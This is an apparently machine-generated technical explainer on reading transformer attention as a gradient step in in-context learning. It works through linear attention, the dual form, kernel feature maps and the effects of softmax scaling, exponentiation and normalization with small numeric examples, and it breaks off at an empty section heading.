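# Softmax and Normalization in the Reading of Attention as a Gradient Step

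## What are attention, softmax and a gradient step?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It handles text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and moves information between positions in the sequence by an operation called attention. Gradient descent trains such networks by changing their weights a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the errors on a set of training examples. Attention and gradient descent seem to have little to do with each other, because attention runs every time the network produces an output, without changing the weights.

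*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposes an influential hypothesis: a transformer that attends to worked examples in its input is in effect doing gradient descent on those examples, within a single pass through the network. The algebra is exact, but only for an attention layer without softmax, the function that turns raw similarity scores into weights. The paper describes this omission as the "first (and only) departure" from the standard layer. Language models in ordinary use keep softmax, so how far the result applies to them depends on what softmax does.

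### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a language model receives the instruction "Translate English to French", then the lines "sea otter => loutre de mer", "peppermint => menthe poivrée" and "cheese =>". A capable model continues with "fromage". The example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reprints it. Brown and colleagues called this ability in-context learning. The worked examples in the prompt are called demonstrations.

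The older way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its input. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in this setting learns a new task or recognizes one from training.

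The demonstrations must therefore affect the answer without changing the weights. In a transformer, they can do this only through attention, which lets the vector at the last position depend on the tokens before it. The other main component of each layer, a small feed-forward network, acts on each position separately.

A prompt consists of $N$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ followed by a test input $x_{N+1}$ whose label is missing. Some papers, including *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), call the test input the query, but "query" has a different meaning in attention. Inputs and labels can both be vectors. In classification, a label is usually a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) puts a vector of zeros in place of the test input's label, which the model must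 predict.

### Attention in three operations

The transformer and its form of attention come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Every position in the sequence holds a vector $h$, and three learned matrices turn it into three further vectors:

$$q = W_Q h, \qquad k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h.$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The position that is collecting information uses its query, and the positions from which it collects use their keys and values. For a prompt with demonstrations, think of the last position as the one with the query $q$, and of demonstration $i$ as the owner of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of query and key is the score,

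$$s_i = q \cdot k_i ,$$

a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways.

Softmax attention turns the scores into weights by three operations, in this order:

1. Divide each score by $\tau = \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key.
2. Exponentiate the result, which gives $\kappa(q, k_i) = \exp(s_i/\tau)$.
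3. Divide by the sum of all the exponentials, the denominator $Z(q) = \sum_j \kappa(q, k_j)$.

The output is the sum of the values under these weights:

$$A(q) = \sum_{i} \frac{\kappa(q, k_i)}{Z(q)}\, v_i .$$

Strictly, softmax is operations 2 and 3 together, and the scaling by $\tau$ comes before it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a tutorial, also scales before applying softmax. Most papers call all three operations "softmax", but a few separate them. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018), for example, uses one symbol for the exponential and another for its sum. The separation matters because $\tau$ is a constant, the exponential $\kappa$ depends on the query and one key, and the denominator $Z$ depends on the query and every key in the prompt.

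In a small example, $d = 4$, so $\tau = 2$, the query is $q = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, and there are three demonstrations.

| Key | Score $s_i$ | $s_i/\tau$ | $\kappa(q,k_i)$ | Weight $\kappa/Z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 |
| $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 |
| $(-1, -1, 0, 0)$ | −2 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 |

Here $Z = 4.086$. If the values are the numbers 1, −1 and −1, the output is $0.665 - 0.245 - 0.090 = 0.33$. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values and lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

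Linear attention drops all three operations and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(q) = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

In the same example it gives $2 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot (-1) + (-2)(-1) = 4$, well outside the range of the values.

Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to grow with the dimension $d$. They reasoned that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Their model had $d = 64$, so a typical raw score would be about 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 receive weights in the ratio $e^8$, roughly 3,000 to 1, so nearly all the weight lands on one key. Small changes in the scores then hardly change the softmax output, which makes the gradients used in training very small. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the ratio to $e$, about 2.7 to 1. Vaswani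 and colleagues suspected that these small gradients were why unscaled attention did worse in high dimensions, and textbooks now repeat this as the standard explanation.

Softmax's denominator is also a design choice. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* tests a variant that replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The motive was that in some tasks, such as answering questions about an image, a larger weight on one object has no reason to reduce the weights on the others.

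A transformer layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer. The layer also adds the attention output to the vector already at that position, so attention supplies a change to that vector. The original design then applied layer normalization, which rescales the resulting vector. This is different from the normalization by $Z$, which acts on the weights inside attention.

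### One gradient step on a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For an input $x$ its output is

$$o = W x .$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ above are linear layers in this sense. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given the target $y$ that the layer should have produced. A common choice is the squared error,

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W x - y \rVert^2 .$$

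The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Each of its entries is the rate at which the loss grows when the corresponding weight grows. One gradient step moves all the weights against the gradient:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \nabla_W \ell .$$

The positive number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

For a linear layer this change has a very simple form. Write the output entry by entry, $o_a = \sum_b W_{ab}\, x_b$. The weight $W_{ab}$ affects only the one output $o_a$, and it does so in proportion to $x_b$. By the chain rule,

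$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ab}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_a}\; x_b .$$

Now collect everything that concerns the output into a single vector, the error signal

$$e = -\eta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o} .$$

The change in the weight $W_{ab}$ is then $e_a x_b$, and for the whole matrix

$$\Delta W = e\, x^{\top} = e \otimes x .$$

This is an outer product, the matrix of products of each entry of one vector with each entry of another. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) defines the error signal this way for any loss, with the step size included. The choice of loss changes $e$ but not the outer-product form. For the squared error, $e = \eta\,(y - Wx)$, the step size times the difference between the target and the layer's output.

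Some numbers again. Let $W$ start as a 2-by-2 matrix of zeros, with $x = (1, 2)$, $y = (1, -1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The layer outputs $(0, 0)$ and the loss is 1. The error signal is $(0.1, -0.1)$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ -0.1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the change is a multiple of the input, and each column is a multiple of the error signal. With the new weights the layer outputs $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the same $x$, halfway to the target, and the loss falls to 0.25.

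A gradient step with step size $\eta$ moves the output on the example that produced it toward the target by $\eta \lVert x \rVert^2$ times the original error. Here $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is 5, so a step size of 0.2 would have hit the target exactly, and anything above 0.4 would have overshot so far that the loss went up. The best step size therefore depends on the size of the input.

With several examples the gradients add, and so do the outer products. Von Oswald and colleagues use the squared error averaged over the $N$ demonstrations, for which one step from the weights $W$ gives

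$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, x_i^{\top}, \qquad e_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,(y_i - W x_i).$$

The step computes all $N$ error signals from the same starting weights. It stores each demonstration as a pair of an error signal and an input, much as attention stores a value and a key for each demonstration. Linear attention over these pairs reproduces the effect of the step exactly.

### Kernels and feature maps

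Softmax attention compares a query and a key using $\kappa$ instead of a plain dot product. The function $\kappa$ is a dot product in another space, and an old theory covers similarity functions of this kind.

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define a kernel as a function of two inputs that satisfies

$$k(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$$

for some function $\phi$, the feature map, which turns each input into a new vector of features. The features are often far more numerous than the entries of the input. The practical attraction is that one can evaluate $k$ directly and never write the features down.

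The squared dot product in two dimensions is small enough to write out in full, and the University of Washington's *Elaboration on Kernel Machine Dot Product Idea*, a one-page course handout, does so. The feature map sends $x = (x_1, x_2)$ to three numbers:

$$\phi(x) = \left(x_1^2,\;\; x_2^2,\;\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_2\right).$$

The dot product of two such vectors is

$$x_1^2 x_1'^2 + x_2^2 x_2'^2 + 2\,x_1 x_2 x_1' x_2' = (x_1 x_1' + x_2 x_2')^2 = (x \cdot x')^2 .$$

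With $x = (1, 2)$ and $x' = (3, 1)$, the plain dot product is 5 and its square is 25. The features are $(1, 4, 2\sqrt{2})$ and $(9, 1, 3\sqrt{2})$, and their dot product is also $9 + 4 + 12 = 25$.

Different feature maps can give the same kernel. Hofmann and colleagues derive the same kernel from all ordered products of the entries, which in two dimensions gives the four features $(x_1^2,\, x_1 x_2,\, x_2 x_1,\, x_2^2)$. Merging the two equal features into one with a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ gives the feature map above.

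A linear layer can take features $\phi(x)$ as input instead of raw vectors, giving the output $W\phi(x)$. The layer is still linear in its weights, and one gradient step still produces an outer product, now $e\,\phi(x)^{\top}$. But the output can be nonlinear in $x$. With the three features above, the layer can represent $x_1 x_2$, which no linear layer on $(x_1, x_2)$ can.

The exponential of a dot product is also a kernel. Hofmann and colleagues obtain this from the power series

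$$e^{t} = 1 + t + \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^3}{6} + \dots$$

Substituting the scaled score $q \cdot k/\tau$ for $t$ in the power series for $e^t$ makes every term a power of a dot product with a positive coefficient. Each power is a kernel whose features are products of a vector's coordinates, and sums of kernels are kernels. So $\kappa(q, k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\tau)$ is a dot product of features of the query and features of the key, but the list of features is infinite. Finite, randomly drawn lists of features can approximate the kernel.

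The theory so far covers $\kappa$ but not the division by $Z$, which has a different precedent in statistics. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson separately proposed predicting a quantity at a new point by averaging the values observed at known points, weighting each value with a kernel and dividing by the sum of the kernel values. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) observes that softmax attention has precisely this form, and that the denominator makes the output an average and steadies the estimate. On this reading, attention averages the values of similar demonstrations, which on its face is different from adjusting a layer's weights to reduce a loss.

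Which of the operations $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $Z$ prevent attention from being a gradient step? Can the gradient step incorporate them through a different choice of features, step size or loss?

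## Why is attention without softmax equal to a gradient step on a linear layer?

Without $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $Z$, attention reduces to $A_{\text{lin}}(q) = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. A linear layer that has taken one gradient step on the demonstrations gives the same output for the input $q$ if the values are the error signals of that step. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, mostly changing the order of multiplication. The condition on the values is harder to justify, because a model's weights determine its values, which need not be the gradient of any sensible loss.

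### The dual form, line by line

Take any $N$ keys and $N$ values, and add up their outer products to form a matrix:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, k_i^{\top}.$$

Now apply this matrix to a query:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W q &= \Big(\sum_i v_i\, k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q \\
&= \sum_i v_i\, (k_i^{\top} q) \\
&= \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i = A_{\text{lin}}(q).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from the first because matrix multiplication is associative. The third line holds because the score $k_i^{\top} q$ is a single number, so it can be moved in front of the vector $v_i$. This result is Proposition 1 of Irie and colleagues. The linear layer combines all the key-value pairs into one matrix before multiplying it by the query, whereas attention keeps the pairs separate and compares the query with each key. Both give the same output for every query.

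Gradient steps also add up outer products, each of an error signal and an input, so a layer that starts from weights $W_0$ and trains on $T$ examples ends with

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, x_t^{\top}.$$

Moving the brackets again gives its output on a test input $x$:

$$W x = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t .$$

This is the dual form, Corollary 1 in the same paper. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values and the test input is the query. The formula holds for any loss and any number of steps. Over several steps, each $e_t$ depends on the weights at its own step, but the sum has the same form. If $x$ is orthogonal to every training input, all the scores are 0 and the layer outputs $W_0 x$, as it did before training. The word "dual" refers only to these two ways of writing one layer. Ren and Liu (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding How Transformers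 Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that this is not its usual meaning in optimization theory.

Irie and colleagues do not claim that the mathematics is new. They credit the dual form of the perceptron, an early linear classifier with a single output, to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr's *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (1964). Irie and colleagues' version covers layers with many outputs and uses the terms keys, queries and values.

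They also used the dual form to look inside trained networks. One, a small network with three linear layers, classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They recorded every input to each layer during training, 384,000 keys per layer, then scored test images against all the keys and added up the scores by digit. On images that the network classified correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one about 75% of the time at the first layer and 85% at the last. These totals need not agree with the network's output, because they leave out the error signals, which are the values in the dual form, and the dual form equals the linear layer only when scores and values are combined.

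### From a prompt to a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, ran the derivation backwards, starting from attention over a prompt and ending with a change in weights. Let $D$ be the set of demonstration tokens, and let $R$ be the remaining tokens, which belong to the test input. Softmax attention weights the values of both sets. Dai and colleagues removed the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt{d}$, then split the sum in two:

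$$A(q) \approx \sum_{j \in R} (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \in D} (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Moving the brackets in each sum turns it into a matrix that acts on $q$:

$$A(q) \approx (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q, \qquad W_{\text{ZSL}} = \sum_{j \in R} v_j k_j^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i \in D} v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, where the prompt has no demonstrations, and ICL stands for in-context learning. On this reading, the rest of the prompt supplies a layer's initial weights, and the demonstrations supply an update to them. $W_{\text{ZSL}}\, q$ is the zero-shot term.

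Dropping $\sqrt{d}$ is harmless because, without the exponential, a constant factor on the scores only rescales the output. Dropping the softmax introduces an approximation error, and Dai and colleagues write "≈" without bounding it. They describe the linear form as a relaxation for qualitative analysis and list it among their limitations.

The name "zero-shot" is less accurate after the first layer. In the first layer, the keys and values of the test input's tokens do not depend on the demonstrations, apart from any shift in their positions. In later layers they do, because those tokens have already attended to the demonstrations. The split into two sums remains exact for linear attention, but in these later layers $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is no longer the matrix that the model would have used without demonstrations.

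### A worked example

Take two demonstrations, with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values $+1$ and $-1$. No other tokens are present, so the starting weights are zero. For the query $(1, 0)$ the scores are 1 and 0, and linear attention gives

$$1 \cdot (+1) + 0 \cdot (-1) = 1 .$$

The weight update is

$$\Delta W = (+1)\,(1, 0) + (-1)\,(0, 1) = (1, -1),$$

a matrix with a single row, since the values are single numbers. Applied to $(1, 0)$, it also gives 1. For the query $(2, 0)$ both routes give 2, a larger number than any of the values.

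Suppose we add another demonstration with key $(1, 1)$ and value 0. Its score with the query $(1, 0)$ is 1, the same as the matching demonstration's. But its outer product is zero, so $\Delta W$ is still $(1, -1)$ and the output is still 1.

### Which loss makes it a gradient step?

Proposition 1 holds for any keys and values, including random ones. Like a gradient step, $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is a sum of outer products, but it is a gradient step only if each value $v_i$ equals an error signal, $-\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial o$, for some loss $\ell$ on a layer that receives $k_i$ as its input. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients", but only by analogy with the error signals in the dual form. Ren and Liu objected that the analogy leaves the loss and the training data unspecified.

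The inner-product loss fills the gap. For one demonstration it is

$$\ell_i(W) = - v_i \cdot (W k_i),$$

minus the dot product of the layer's prediction and the value, which acts as the target. Its derivative with respect to the output $W k_i$ is $-v_i$, so the error signal is $\eta\, v_i$. With $\eta = 1$, the error signal is the value itself. One step on the sum of these losses then gives exactly $\Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$, whatever the starting weights. Ren and Liu use a loss of this kind, with the keys as training inputs and the values as their labels. It is a common reading in research on linear attention, and *Cartridges* (2025) states it as a lemma.

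*FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) describes this loss as unbounded, which means that it can fall without limit. In the worked example, the summed loss is 0 before the step and $-2$ after it. The gradient does not depend on the weights, so a second step adds the same matrix again. The weights become $(2, -2)$, the outputs on the two demonstrations double to 2 and $-2$, and the loss falls to $-4$, even though the layer had already matched both values after the first step.

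With the squared error, each update depends on how far the outputs are from the targets. With step size 1 and the loss summed over the demonstrations, the first step from zero weights also gives $(1, -1)$. The outputs now equal the targets, so the second step changes nothing. The first steps agree because the squared error's signal is $\eta\,(v_i - W k_i)$, which is $\eta\, v_i$ when $W$ is zero. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) accordingly describes linear attention as a single batch gradient step on the squared error from zero weights.

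That reading needs both conditions, a single batch and a zero start.

Suppose the same demonstration appears twice, with key $(1, 0)$ and value 1. Linear attention adds both copies, and so does a batch gradient step, which computes both error signals at the starting weights. The output for the query $(1, 0)$ is 2. If the layer instead takes one squared-error step per demonstration, again with step size 1, the first step removes the error, so the second changes nothing and the output stays at 1. Updating one demonstration at a time in this way is the delta rule, which a variant of linear attention called DeltaNet uses. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) presents it as an improvement on plain outer-product storage, a kind of memory that Kohonen proposed in 1972.

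The match between attention and a squared-error step relies on the layer starting at zero, but in Dai and colleagues' reading it starts at $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. A squared-error step from there, with the values as targets, would store $v_i - W_{\text{ZSL}} k_i$, whereas attention stores $v_i$. The two match again if the targets are defined as $v_i + W_{\text{ZSL}} k_i$. But the same redefinition would turn any linear attention layer with any values into a squared-error step, so it is not evidence that the layer learns from its prompt.

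The direction of the gradient step depends on how one reads the values. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers containing a small inner network that takes gradient steps toward predicting values from keys while the model runs. They proved that when the inner network's last layer is linear, the result is a form of linear attention for any loss, and each value in that attention equals minus the step size times the output gradient.

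Liu and colleagues then retrained three such models from scratch with the sign of the inner step reversed, so that every step made the fit worse. Performance barely changed. The language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) went from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.61%. They explain that the learned value matrix absorbs the change of sign. So we cannot tell from the algebra alone whether attention reduces an error on the demonstrations; we also have to know what the values contain.

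### Choosing the weights, then training them

Von Oswald and colleagues decided what the values contain. Dai and colleagues had taken a pretrained model's matrices as they came, whereas von Oswald and colleagues wrote down matrices that make one linear attention head take a squared-error step for linear regression. Each token holds an input and its label side by side, $(x_i, y_i)$. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and erase $y$, so the scores are plain dot products of inputs. The value matrix computes

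$$v_i = W_0 x_i - y_i ,$$

the layer's current prediction minus the target, and writes it into the label's slot. An output matrix multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. Attention therefore adds to the label slot of token $j$ the quantity

$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x_j)\,(W_0 x_i - y_i) = -\Delta W x_j ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the gradient step on the averaged squared error. The values have the opposite sign to the error signals, and the construction corrects this at the end. The test token starts with $-W_0 x_{N+1}$ in its label slot and finishes with $-(W_0 + \Delta W)\, x_{N+1}$. Multiplying by $-1$ gives the prediction of a layer that has taken the step.

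The head also changes each demonstration's label from $y_j$ to $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, so the next layer computes its values from the remaining error. A stack of $K$ such layers takes $K$ gradient steps.

Only the demonstrations can supply keys and values here. If the test token also supplied them, its input would enter the weight matrix and the output would no longer be linear in that input. This restriction is unnecessary when $W_0$ is zero, because the test token then has value 0 and adds nothing to the output, like the extra demonstration in the worked example.

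The construction doesn't show what a layer learns in training, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task used its own random weight matrix to map ten-dimensional inputs to noiseless one-dimensional labels. The layer received ten demonstrations and a test input, and they trained it on new tasks at every step to reduce its squared error on the test label. They compared the trained layer with the hand-built one, starting from $W_0 = 0$ and using the single value of $\eta$ that performed best in a search over 10,000 tasks.

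The trained and constructed layers had the same loss, and their predictions agreed almost perfectly on 10,000 further tasks. Their weights also matched after correcting for scale, since multiplying the value side of a linear attention layer by a constant and dividing the key-query side by it doesn't change the layer's output. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well.

This is strong evidence for a small case, but it does not show which of the two losses the layer's update follows, because the squared error and the inner-product loss give the same first step from zero weights, $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. Von Oswald and colleagues ran a further test that does distinguish them, applying the trained layer repeatedly although they had trained it for a single application. At full strength, the layer's loss and that of gradient descent soon diverged. With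 each update scaled by 0.75, both fell steadily over 50 applications. Repeated steps on the inner-product loss could not do this, because its update never shrinks.

The match with plain gradient descent weakens with more layers. A two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. It matched GD++, the paper's name for a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps.

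In these experiments, training fixes the step size $\eta/N$ in the layer's weights, so the layer uses the same value for every prompt. That value is the best compromise over the tasks seen in training. When von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent rose together. A step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones, and linear attention cannot reduce it for a particular prompt.

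### What the identity rests on

The derivations keep the prompt fixed while the query varies, and the keys and values do not depend on the query. They use three properties of linear attention, all of which softmax disturbs.

1. The output is linear in the query. Doubling $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ doubled the output from 1 to 2, and the output for a sum of two queries is the sum of their outputs.
2. Demonstrations add independently. Demonstration $i$ contributes $(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$ whatever else the prompt contains, so a demonstration with value 0 leaves no trace, however well its key matches the query.
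3. One weight matrix serves every query. The matrix $(1, -1)$ depends only on the demonstrations. A model can compute it before any query arrives and then discard the keys and values, which is how linear transformers save memory on long inputs.

A layer that acts directly on $q$ is linear in the query exactly when a single weight matrix serves every query. When the layer acts on nonlinear features $\phi(q)$ instead, one matrix can still serve every query, but the output is no longer linear in $q$.

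## What breaks when softmax is put back?

Softmax attention scales the scores by $\tau$, exponentiates them, and normalizes the result. The scaling preserves the match with a gradient step. The exponential makes the output nonlinear in the query, and the normalization makes each demonstration's contribution depend on all the others.

The small example from the last section shows each change. Its two demonstrations have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values $+1$ and $-1$. The last column of the table adds a demonstration with key $(1, 0)$ and value 0, whose outer product is zero. The scaling row uses $\tau = \sqrt{2}$, and the two rows below it use $\tau = 1$ to keep the numbers simple.

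| Operations in use | Query $(1,0)$ | Query $(2,0)$ | Query $(1,0)$, extra demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (linear attention) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scaling | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 1.72 | 6.39 | 1.72 |
| Exponential and denominator | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

### Scaling and the exponential

Since $(q \cdot k)/\tau = (q/\tau) \cdot k$, dividing the scores by $\tau$ is the same as dividing the query by $\tau$. In linear attention this only rescales the output. When the scores are exponentiated, $\tau$ also controls how far large scores outweigh small ones, but it still acts only through the query, so a model can absorb it into $W_Q$.

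With the exponential and no denominator, the output is

$$\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

For the query $(1, 0)$ this is $e - 1 = 1.72$, and for $(2, 0)$ it is $e^2 - 1 = 6.39$. Doubling the query multiplies the output by 3.7, so no fixed matrix applied to $q$ can produce these outputs.

Additivity survives. Demonstration $i$ contributes $\exp(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$, which depends on the query and on that demonstration's own key and value. The extra demonstration contributes $e \cdot 0 = 0$, and the output stays at 1.72. A single weight matrix also still serves every query, provided that it acts on the features $\phi(q)$ of the exponential kernel:

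$$\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\, \phi(q).$$

The matrix in brackets is one gradient step on the inner-product loss for a linear layer with inputs $\phi(k_i)$. The exponential therefore changes which layer the step updates.

Training a linear layer doesn't change its output for a test input orthogonal to every training input. With the exponential, however, a key orthogonal to the query has score 0 and weight $e^0 = 1$, so its value enters the output in full. This happens because the power series of $e^t$ starts with the constant 1. Every input therefore shares a constant feature, and no two inputs are orthogonal in feature space.

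### The denominator

Dividing by $Z$ gives $(e - 1)/(e + 1) = 0.46$ for the query $(1, 0)$ and 0.76 for $(2, 0)$. For a query $(q_1, q_2)$ in this example, linear attention outputs $q_1 - q_2$. Softmax attention outputs $\tanh\big((q_1 - q_2)/2\big)$, which levels off at 1 and $-1$.

The extra demonstration leaves the numerator at $e - 1$ but raises the denominator from $e + 1$ to $2e + 1$, so the output drops from 0.46 to 0.27, although the demonstration contributes nothing to the gradient.

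A useless example can weaken a gradient step too. If the loss is an average over the demonstrations, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, a third example changes the factor $1/N$ from $1/2$ to $1/3$, which multiplies the output for every query by 2/3. Softmax instead multiplies the output by 0.58 for the query $(1, 0)$, by 0.53 for $(2, 0)$ and by 0.79 for $(0, 1)$. With softmax, the matrix of stored features still exists, but each query divides its result by a different number.

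The general rule appears in *One Distribution, Two Channels* (2026), which concerns the discarding of old keys and values to save memory. Let $M$ be the entries that stay in the prompt, with output $o_M$, and let $E$ be a group of further entries. Including $E$ changes the output by

$$\pi_E(q)\,\big(\bar v_E(q) - o_M(q)\big),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the share of the total weight that falls on $E$ and $\bar v_E$ is the output of attention over $E$ alone. In the example these are 0.42 and 0, so the change is $0.42 \times (0 - 0.46) = -0.20$. For a sum without a denominator, the change would be the sum over $E$, whatever $M$ contains.

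The bracket resembles an error, a target minus a current prediction, and $\pi_E$ resembles a step size. But this correction applies to the output for one query, whereas a gradient step updates weights that all queries share.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, also locate the break in the normalization. They prove that attention with a kernel in place of the raw score can perform a gradient step on the kernel's features, for classification and starting from zero weights. They note that softmax attention is not of this type because it is normalized. A kernel depends only on its two inputs, whereas a softmax weight also changes when an unrelated key is added to the prompt. Irie and colleagues suggest softmax as a more powerful kernel for the dual form, but that description fits only the exponential, not the division by $Z$.

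### Outputs cannot leave the range of the values

The output of softmax attention is a weighted average of the values, so it always lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages. The hull is an interval when the values are numbers and a triangle for three vectors. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* describes this as interpolation, rather than extrapolation, in the space of values.

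A gradient step on a linear layer can extrapolate. Suppose the demonstrations have inputs 1 and 2 with labels 1 and 2, and the weight starts at zero. One step on half the summed squared error with step size 0.2 gives the weight $0.2 \times (1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2) = 1$, so the layer predicts 3 for the input 3. A softmax head whose values are the labels can't output anything above 2. A later matrix can widen the head's range, but only by the same factor for every query, so the linear layer's prediction for a large enough input still falls outside it.

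Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) also noted, in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, that the context contributes less to an untrained softmax layer's output when the context is longer. At the start of training the scores are close to 0, so each of $N$ tokens receives a weight of about $1/N$, and averaging $N$ independent random values divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. In a summed gradient step, by contrast, more examples produce a larger update on average.

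They also tested how much the restriction matters in training. In one task, a network had to point to the smallest, the first or the largest of 128 integers, depending on the input. They trained softmax models and several alternatives, including one that used raw scores as weights, over eight model sizes and ten learning rates. Every type learned the task at some setting, but the softmax models did so over a narrower range. The convex hull therefore didn't stop small networks, with two layers and four heads, from solving this task. The hull does limit what a single head can compute, and the gradient-step identity describes a single head's computation.

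### No weight is negative

In a trained linear layer, a test input that points away from a training input receives that example's correction with the sign reversed. Linear attention outputs $-1$ for the query $(-1, 0)$ because the demonstration whose input points the opposite way has weight $-1$. Softmax gives that demonstration a positive weight, 0.27. The output is still negative, at $-0.46$, but only because the other demonstration has value $-1$ and a larger weight. If both values were $+1$, linear attention would output $-1$ and softmax would output $+1$.

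The restriction to positive weights starts with the exponential. The denominator makes it more limiting by fixing the sum of the weights as well.

Richter and Wattenhofer prove that no weighted average of this kind can represent exclusive or, the function that is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. If the inputs are equal, their values are equal too, and the output is that shared value. If the inputs differ, the output lies on the line segment between the two possible values. A linear read-out that classifies both ends of the segment as "same" must also classify every point in between as "same". Raw scores can represent the function. If the inputs are coded as $-1$ and $+1$, with the first input as the query, both inputs as keys, and both values set to 1, the output is $1 + x_1 x_2$, which is 2 for equal inputs and 0 for different ones.

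It is less clear how much this matters in a whole transformer. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) studies a model that represents words by fixed "sense" vectors and mixes them with context-dependent weights. Softmax weights can express "mostly finance, partly river" but not "finance, and not river", which needs a negative weight, as in $1.5u - 0.5v$ for finance sense $u$ and river sense $v$. The paper argues that negative weights add little in an ordinary transformer, because the learned value and output matrices can already reverse signs and several heads can cancel one another.

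The gradient-step reading of a single head can't make full use of a learned matrix's ability to reverse a value's sign. The matrix reverses the sign for all queries at once, but a gradient step adds a demonstration's error signal for some queries and subtracts it for others.

Gradient descent can also produce negative weights directly. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026), each training step adds an entry with its own weight to a softmax memory, and the update rule sometimes makes this weight negative. Negative terms can cancel positive ones in the denominator and leave it close to zero, which makes the output unstable. One proposed remedy is to clip these weights.

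### Some changes to the demonstrations have no effect

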